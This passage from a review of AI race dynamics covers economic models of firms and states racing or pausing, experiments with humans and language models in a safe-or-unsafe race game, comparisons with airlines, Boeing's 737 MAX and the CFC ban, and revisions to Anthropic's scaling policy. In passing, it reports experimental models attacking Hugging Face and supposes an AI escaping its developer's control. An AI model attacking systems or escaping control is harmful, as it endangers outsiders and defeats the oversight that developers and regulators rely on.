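All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing, but developers have internal models that rivals know little about. In a version of the model where progress becomes visible only after a delay, a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival can never close. With the same numbers, pacing at a hazard of 0.08 remains viable with a delay of up to about 3.1 years. At 0.06 the limit is one year, and it falls to zero as the hazard approaches 0.05. These limits rest on invented values of a, b and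 g, though they look generous because developers seldom keep a model to themselves for years. This version also assumes that a model causes no danger until its release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The paper suggests letting outside evaluators track internal progress, which would shorten the delay.

Firms also need to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, when asked, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects that the other may be one that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make matters worse. A firm that will quickly learn when its rival has stopped is tempted to let the rival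 stop first, and if both think this way, neither stops early.

### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model decide how fast to develop, while Choi and colleagues study when to release a product that may be unsafe. In their model, each of two companies can release its product in the first of two periods, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second period whether to release it. A company that finds its product unsafe after release can withdraw it without further harm.

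Suppose two companies have products so alike that either both are safe or neither is. A safe product earns $100 million per period, an unsafe one costs $1 billion in liability, and there is a 10 percent chance that the products are unsafe. Tests catch every danger. Releasing without testing then loses an average of $10 million in the first period ($90 million in expected profit minus $100 million in expected liability). If both companies release at once, they split that loss. Together they would earn the most by testing first, but a company that releases alone keeps more than half of the market later, so whether they test first depends on the size of that advantage.

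| First mover's later market share | Gain from early release if the rival waits ($m) | Gain if the rival also releases early ($m) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 | 13 | Both release early |
| 60% | −1 | 4 | Both release early or both wait |
| 55% | −5.5 | −0.5 | Both wait |

With a 60 percent share, neither company wants to go first, but each would follow a rival that did. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. In such a race, each company earns $40 million, compared with $45 million if both wait. Similar products make a race more likely, since a head start matters most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe and stays on the market.

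Companies can also wait too long for their own good. If two companies have similar products, one company's release shows the other whether its own product is safe. Suppose each company's tests catch 93 percent of unsafe products and going first secures only 52 percent of the later market. A company that goes first expects to earn $36.8 million, while a rival that watches and follows expects $43.2 million. If both wait, each expects $38.2 million. So neither goes first, although together they would earn $80 million if one released early and only $76.5 million if both wait.

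That is a failure for the companies, but not necessarily for the public. Choi and colleagues find that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither company releases early. The reasoning also depends on the company being able to withdraw its product. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control, because the developer would discover the danger too late to act on it.

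Besides higher liability, they propose reducing the value of being first, for instance through public support for models that anyone can download. They think direct regulation may be necessary where fear of missing out drives the race.

### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

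In the model, a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with a probability of 15 percent, and one that wins while pausing causes none. A safe win is worth 1, a loss to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. The formulas in the paper's appendix give two thresholds for C if the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and chance plays only a modest part in who wins. A state does better to pause if C exceeds about 1.6 when its rival pauses, or about 8.9 when its rival races. Between these thresholds, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so, and below 1.6 both race. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

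A large lead can make the two states choose differently. With a lead of 0.2 on the paper's scale and C = 2, the leading state pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The trailing state races even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

The results are probably too favourable to a moratorium. If both states pause in this model, they still have the same chance of winning and lose nothing from the delay, so a joint pause beats a joint race even if a catastrophe costs nothing. A real moratorium would postpone medical and economic benefits, and governments would weigh that loss. The paper also argues that governments now see the cost of losing control as higher than they used to, citing opinion polls, expert statements and new AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing worry, but they don't show whether any government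 values C at 0.5, 5 or 50.

### When restraint pays

A firm's restraint can influence its rivals only if they can see it and respond, which competitors in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan cannot do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a slower pace because each expects its rival to speed up if it does. If the delay in seeing a rival's progress is long enough, they race again, even though the firms and the danger are the same.

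Whether firms race also depends on how much a rival's success harms them. In the same model, the range of hazards in which firms can end up in a race they would both rather avoid is (1 − g)b wide. If a rival's progress did not harm a firm, b would be zero and so would the width of that range. The first mover's market share in Choi and colleagues' model, the winner's advantage W among states, and the size of the prize in Gan's model have a similar effect.

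In Tan's model, the danger is the same whoever wins, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. That prospect can make both states pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the danger depends on whether the winner raced.

Even when all these conditions favour restraint, self-interested firms protect outsiders only if the danger is large compared with the profits. With the numbers used above, two firms facing a hazard of 2 percent a year both prefer to race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 18 percent. More trust or better monitoring would not change that, because neither firm wants to slow down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted other people's losses.

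## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

The economic models assume that firms work out their best move and make it. Researchers can test whether people behave that way by paying them to compete in a simulated race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them at random and asked each to play a company competing for "technological supremacy". Participants earned a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

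### The rules, and one race

In each round both players choose at the same time. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe development moves it 1.5. Each choice also pays a small amount immediately, in units worth 2p:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end wins 100 units, or tied companies split it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser keeps its small earnings and has no risk of a setback.

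A five-round race might go like this:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | Steps so far (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5, 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5, 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5, 6 |

A wins and holds 108.4 units, or about £2.17. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds and the maximum risk is 60 percent, so its risk of a setback is 36 percent and it earns 69.4 units on average. B finishes with 6.6 units, about 13p. If A had played Safe in round 4, the companies would have tied. A's risk would have been 24 percent, but its average earnings would have fallen to 43.3 units because it would have shared the prize.

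With a 60 percent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each on average, and two who always choose Unsafe earn 27.2. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 48.6, and the rival earns 5.4. A player who must pick one option for the whole race therefore does best by matching the rival, so both can end up in a race that neither wants, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This dilemma doesn't arise with a 10 percent maximum, because two Unsafe players earn slightly more (61.2) than two Safe ones.

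### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, but from the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. They also expected players' general taste for risk to matter, and measured it by offering six gambles that ranged from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players' choice of gamble did not predict how they raced.

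The researchers added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups. However, the three groups played on different dates and differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The differences between groups are no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

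The other findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after the planned tests had failed. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, equivalent to the difference between a 50 percent chance and a chance of about 70 percent. The pattern holds when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move and how the other factors combine.

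The link between a player's choice and the rival's previous move is weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered to test players' appetite for risk. That analysis lets each pair have its own overall tendency to play Unsafe. The odds of playing Unsafe after the rival does so then rise by a factor of only 1.3, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Since the pairs were formed at random, partners who behaved alike probably influenced each other, but it is less certain that they were reacting to the rival's most recent move.

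The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives Unsafe development, has less support. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead if anything made Unsafe more likely, with each extra step raising the estimated odds by nearly a fifth.

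Under the rules, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can play Unsafe at no risk and earn more in every round. This is a simpler explanation for the effect of race position than the fear of falling behind, to which Fernández Domingos and Han attribute it.

They also built a model with four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe play the same move every round, whatever the rival does. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move, while Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe and then also copies. Players in a simulated population tend to switch to whichever strategy earns more. Always Safe does badly at every level of risk, because a rival can play Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent, that single Unsafe move carries a risk of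 only 10 percent.

When simulated players strongly favour copying profitable strategies, Always Unsafe dominates at 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. Unsafe play should then be almost universal at 10 and 60 percent and almost absent at 90 percent. Real players behaved very differently. The model comes close to the data only when simulated players favour profitable strategies weakly and often switch at random. It shows that copying a rival could sustain Unsafe play, but it is weak evidence that copying explains the real players' behaviour.

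### What the race leaves out

Every participant faced one rival and competed for the same prize. Because no group played alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, and therefore cannot measure crowding out. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they never varied the competitive structure. They still advise policymakers to reduce competitive pressure, which may be good advice, although they did not test it.

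The game also had no externality, because a player who chose Unsafe endangered only their own earnings. In most of the formal race models, one firm's disaster harms everyone. Participants might have been more careful if they could have wiped out a stranger's earnings, or less careful if the stranger had borne most of the loss.

The players were 28 years old on average and had no employees, investors or regulators to answer to. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people respond to a rival than about how often a company would choose the unsafe option.

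### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player game, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 73 to 83 percent for the Gemini models. Humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, but a model with a similar average did not necessarily play like a person.

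For five of the models, Pham and colleagues give rates of Unsafe play at each maximum risk. The human figures here start from the second round:

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
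| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but the two GPT models did not. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's previous move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was a poor predictor for GPT-5-nano, whose choices followed its position in the race more closely. People differed from one another far more than repeated runs of a single model did.

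Adding competitors had no consistent effect. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83 and 87 percent. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players, so even a steady trend would have been hard to interpret. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect, with Unsafe play rising by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when a company's executive was described as a risk-taker instead of as very cautious.

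A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues also tested comprehension, collecting 685 answers to questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of a race. The models were right 97 percent of the time about the rules and every time about the payoff for a single round. But they were right only 37 percent of the time about where a race stood, 22 percent about how a move would change the position, and 17 percent when they had to calculate an expected payoff. Giving them the results of the arithmetic raised overall accuracy from 52 to 76 percent.

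In another check, the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and set the same game in different stories. The story changed how the model played only when P meant Safe. The choice of letter should not matter to a player that understands the game.

The main comprehension test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven compared. Qwen made mistakes, but the test does not show whether Claude Opus 5 understood the race. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human participants in this game, and their results provide little evidence of how a company's managers would behave.

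### Experiments that change the competition

Other contest experiments do vary the number of rivals, though none involves AI. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 units in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any amount in a lottery. A bet lost with 80 percent probability and otherwise usually paid four times the stake. Whoever had the most units after the draw won a cash prize, and the units were otherwise worthless. The best bet was zero. In a group of four, a student who bet less than the others would win whenever none of the other three won the lottery, which happens 51 percent of the time, while a bet wins the lottery only 20 percent of the time.

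Students with one rival bet 17.8 units on average, and students with three rivals bet 36.7. When groups of four also learned how many units each round's winner had finished with, the average rose to about 50. The effect of this information is easier to interpret than the effect of adding rivals, which changes the odds of winning as well as the feeling of competition. Knowing the winner's total did not make betting more valuable, but it led students to bet more, especially after a high total. Some students learned to stop betting, but those who never tried a bet of zero increased their bets as the experiment went on.

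More rivals do not always mean more risk. In Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, players opened up to 100 boxes to collect green chips, and one box held a red chip that destroyed the rest and carried a penalty. Under one rule, each extra green chip improved a player's chance of the prize. Under the other, the player with the most chips won outright. The results in Spadoni and Potters give the average risk taken, on a scale of 0 to 100:

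| | Two players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
| More chips give a better chance | 36 | 35 |
| Most chips wins | 38 | 51 |

Adding rivals increased risk-taking only when a tiny lead was enough to win everything. This fits the race models, in which the danger depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth. However, the evidence for eight players is limited because there were only six groups under each rule.

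*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) compared players in a contest with players deciding alone. Players watched a project's value move up and down at random, with a tendency to fall, and chose when to stop. In the contest, the higher final value won a prize. Theory predicts that players will sometimes gamble by continuing in the contest, but will stop at once when alone. Players gambled in much the same way in both conditions, apparently because some of them enjoy it. When the project was falling fastest, they were more likely to stop immediately in the contest than when alone. Some of the Unsafe play in the AI race might therefore have occurred even without a rival.

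Such disagreements between experiments are common. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) compared 45 experimental designs for testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied much more between designs than chance would explain, so a single experiment is a weak guide to what another reasonable design would find.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Underperforming professionals took more risk when their pay depended on beating others, and also when they merely saw a ranking. Students responded only to the pay. This supports the idea that people who fall behind take more risk, and suggests that professional pride can have this effect even without a prize. However, Embrey and colleagues point out that riskier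 investments in that study also earned more on average, so taking more risk was not necessarily a mistake.

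## What other industries show about profit and safety

US airlines must disclose their finances, and the government records their accidents, so researchers can compare the two over decades. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose counted every accident that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, and measured profitability by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs.

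The cost of an accident lowers an airline's profits in the same year. To avoid mistaking that effect for a cause, Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profit margin. Rose also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines, such as better technology.

A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the effect is larger and more precisely estimated when Rose compares each airline only with its own average. That comparison also answers the objection that good managers produce both profits and safety, because it removes lasting differences between airlines. It cannot rule out the possibility that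 a change within an airline, such as a badly handled merger, harms both.

By this second method, the same rise in margin corresponds to about 20 percent fewer accidents for small airlines, 13 percent fewer for medium-sized ones and 5 percent fewer for the largest, though the estimate for the largest is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety, may constrain them more tightly.

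BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Peter Madsen's later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline's results were close to its financial target, and each 10 percent away from the target, in either direction, lowered the likelihood by 7 percent. Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to meet a goal that is within reach, often without realising it. His results imply that an airline becomes safer after its profits collapse, the opposite of what Rose's results imply. The two studies cover different periods and measure financial pressure differently, and other studies have also produced conflicting results on whether profitable airlines are safer.

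### Earnings targets and injured workers

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) found a similar pattern outside aviation. Stock analysts forecast each company's profit per share, and investors can punish even a tiny miss. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22 percent after it missed a forecast by one cent. A company that only just meets its forecast is therefore more likely than most to have strained to do so.

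Caskey and Ozel combined the financial accounts of 868 companies with more than 35,000 annual injury reports from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011. They compared companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. The median workplace in the first group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, against 3.69 in the second, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. After adjusting for other factors, they found a gap of 5 to 15 percent, which they summarize as roughly 12 percent.

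Injuries in the first group rose when employees produced more and when the company cut discretionary spending, a broad category that includes training and oversight. Companies do not publish their safety spending separately, so this is indirect evidence that safety spending was crowded out.

Busy workplaces could also explain part of the result, since a surge in orders might tire workers and lift profits just over the forecast without any manager chasing a target. But then companies that beat the forecast comfortably should have had even more injuries, and they had fewer. Companies that pushed to meet the forecast and still missed it are in the comparison group, which would make the measured gap too small. Employers supply the injury figures, and a company willing to manipulate its earnings might also under-report injuries.

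The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and among companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case managers had a more immediate reason to care about injuries.

Earnings pressure may also worsen externalities such as pollution. A 2022 study by Thomas and colleagues, which UCLA Anderson Review summarises, found that US companies released 15 percent more toxic material when they were close to their earnings forecasts.

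Investors' attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* links more analysts to fewer injuries, and finds that managers talk about safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts take part. This is compatible with the earlier result, since analysts may improve safety by asking questions and worsen it by setting forecasts that managers try to meet. UCLA Anderson Review also describes research in which safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies. Possible reasons are that the companies no longer faced pressure from forecasts and that the new owners wanted a clean record before selling. So a company can become safer even under strong pressure to make money.

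### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced the decisions behind the crashes in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), drawing on two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records.

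Boeing was competing with the A320neo, a new aircraft from its European rival Airbus. In 2011, by one industry analyst's estimate, a completely new aircraft would have cost Boeing about $10 billion and new engines for the existing 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines, which were larger and sat in a different position. This made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

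Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines to adopt. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. With 200 firm orders and 191 options, that could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that avoiding this training was a "design objective". Several decisions followed from that aim or from the wish to save money:

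| Decision | Reason in the records |
|---|---|
| Cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing (2012) | Lower programme costs |
| Present MCAS as an addition to an existing system (2013) | Avoid extra cost, certification work and training |
| Reject a computer-based check on airspeed readings (2013) | Cost, and the risk of having to train pilots in simulators |
| Leave out a modern crew-alerting system, with the FAA's permission | Expense and impracticality |

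MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor failed and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. Most pilots had not known the system existed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the result, and no rule required it to.

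In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

The FAA had also delegated some of its checks of Boeing's designs to Boeing employees. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of the employees who did these checks knew about the 10-second test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. After the first crash, a draft FAA review concluded that the certification had complied with the agency's rules.

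The records link commercial aims directly to pilot training and to the equipment Boeing rejected, and less directly to the use of a single sensor. Boeing engineers asked about relying on one sensor, but colleagues seem to have believed that pilots would cope, and the chief project engineer said he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor when he approved the redesign. Bad engineering judgement and commercial pressure both contributed, and nobody can say what Boeing would have built without a rival. Airbus faced the same competition, and its aircraft had no comparable disaster.

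A shortage of money, one possible explanation for Rose's results, does not fit this case, because Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019. The threat of lawsuits and a ruined reputation did not prevent the crashes, although the grounding that followed cost Boeing far more than the Southwest discount would have.

### Why flying stayed safe after deregulation

Until 1978, a federal board controlled US airlines' fares and routes. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service. Rose recounts that some people feared the airlines' good safety record had depended on this arrangement. Passengers can compare fares but cannot inspect maintenance. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie quotes the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, who claimed in 1990 that intense price competition had damaged safety.

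Rose found no rise in accident risk after airline deregulation. From 1957 to 1986, holding other factors constant, the accident rate fell by about 7 percent a year, enough to halve it every ten years. By the time of Madsen's study, a passenger taking one domestic flight a day could expect to fly for 36,000 years before dying in a crash.

Airline deregulation provides something close to the before-and-after comparison that outsiders lack for AI developers, because the government sharply increased competition in an industry whose accidents it was already counting. But better aircraft and air traffic control were already reducing accidents, which might have fallen even faster without price competition. Rose's sample also leaves out small commuter airlines.

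Congress had deregulated fares and routes but not safety. The FAA still certified aircraft and pilots, inspected maintenance and could ground an airline that broke the rules. An independent federal board investigated accidents and published the causes, so every airline could learn from another's crash. Insurers could charge a dangerous airline more. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Rose's data cannot separate the effects of these arrangements, but the 737 MAX shows that they depend on the regulator learning what the company knows.

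### How a ban on CFCs came to suit their makers

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The damage was a global externality, and no producer could prevent it by stopping alone.

DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), made roughly a quarter of the world's supply and opposed strict limits for years. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost more, so nobody would buy them unless regulation restricted CFCs. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, with further US regulation likely, DuPont supported an international limit. A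 limit in the United States alone would have shifted business to European producers.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988, DuPont still told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a new scientific assessment, the company promised to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 on a full phase-out and then brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

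By then the Montreal Protocol suited the leading producers. Many firms could make CFCs, but the substitutes required research and new plants that large chemical companies could best afford. The ban created a market for the substitutes, which had been missing in 1980. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only it could easily meet, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026). A rule that benefits an incumbent can still protect the public, as the Montreal Protocol did.

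Trade measures stopped producers from avoiding the treaty by moving to countries outside it. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from those countries, and later exports to them, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid the additional cost of switching from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to create the fund. Every UN member state eventually joined.

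Governments could also check whether the ban was working by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there cracked down.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

| | Record of harm | Agreed tests | Regulator | Main victims |
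|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline operations | Decades of accident data | Yes | Experienced | Passengers and crew |
| Workplaces | Injury reports from employers | For many known hazards | Experienced | Employees |
| 737 MAX | None before its first flights | Yes, with a wrong assumption about pilots | Experienced, but reliant on Boeing | Passengers and crew |
| CFCs | Measurements of the atmosphere | Yes | National agencies under a treaty | Everyone, including future generations |
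| Frontier AI | Incomplete, much of it held by developers | Few, and still changing | New laws, little experience | Customers, outsiders or everyone |

The average airline in Rose's sample had a fatal accident only about once every six years, which was too rare to study with much precision. Rose therefore concentrated on all accidents, reasonably assuming that fatal and non-fatal ones have the same underlying causes. Nobody knows whether a similar assumption holds for AI, so a drop in everyday failures could be poor evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

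Incident counts can mislead in another way. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, but Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes many incidents may be more careful than one that publishes none.

Big airlines' safety hardly varied with profit, but this may be because the FAA supervised them closely. Frontier AI developers are also large and well funded, but they have no equivalent supervision. They also replace their models every few months, so each release is more like certifying a new aircraft than flying a familiar one for another year. The 737 MAX had been in service for 17 months before its first crash, longer than many AI models remain their company's best.

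The results on earnings targets are easier to apply to AI because they concern how managers behave under a deadline, not how an aircraft works. They suggest that pressure is most harmful when a target is nearly met and the consequences of carelessness are distant. A developer trying to release a model before a rival may be in that position. Still, a 12 percent difference in workplace injuries does not show how much testing such a developer would skip.

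CFCs had no single identifiable victim, but governments still agreed on a binding rule. Agreement was easier because people who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which chemical produced it, so a safe substitute could satisfy them. Some AI dangers, such as wrong legal advice, are also things no customer wants. Others come from the ability the customer is buying. A model that finds software flaws so that its owner can repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker, and a substitute without that ability would be a worse product.

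## What AI companies have done with their own safety policies

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, when no law required one. Eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times and keeps the old versions online, so anyone can see how its promises changed as competition intensified.

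### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels biologists use for dangerous germs. A level-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but is too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A level-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or could act on its own to a limited degree. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

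The policy contained a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or release if safeguards fall short of a stated level. Anthropic promised to do this whenever its ability to build new models outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a race to the bottom. Williams and Freund found one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

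Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In the main text, Anthropic still promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with the same promise.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If rivals are less careful |
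|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Do not train or release | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No general promise to pause | The strictest safeguards become advice to the whole industry |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing | As in 3.0 |

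The early policy changed what the company worked on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, thinks that without something like it Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this work needed help from people in many departments who had other priorities. But he is unsure that the result was worth the effort, and worries that the policy's focus on stolen model weights drew attention away from ordinary computer security.

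Anthropic also did not fully follow its policy. Its review of the first year (Anthropic, 2026) listed small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be true, but outsiders could not easily tell whether the change was a sensible correction or a loosening of the policy.

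### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

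Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited the difficulty of applying its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Anthropic also said it might be unable to meet the next levels alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not currently possible.

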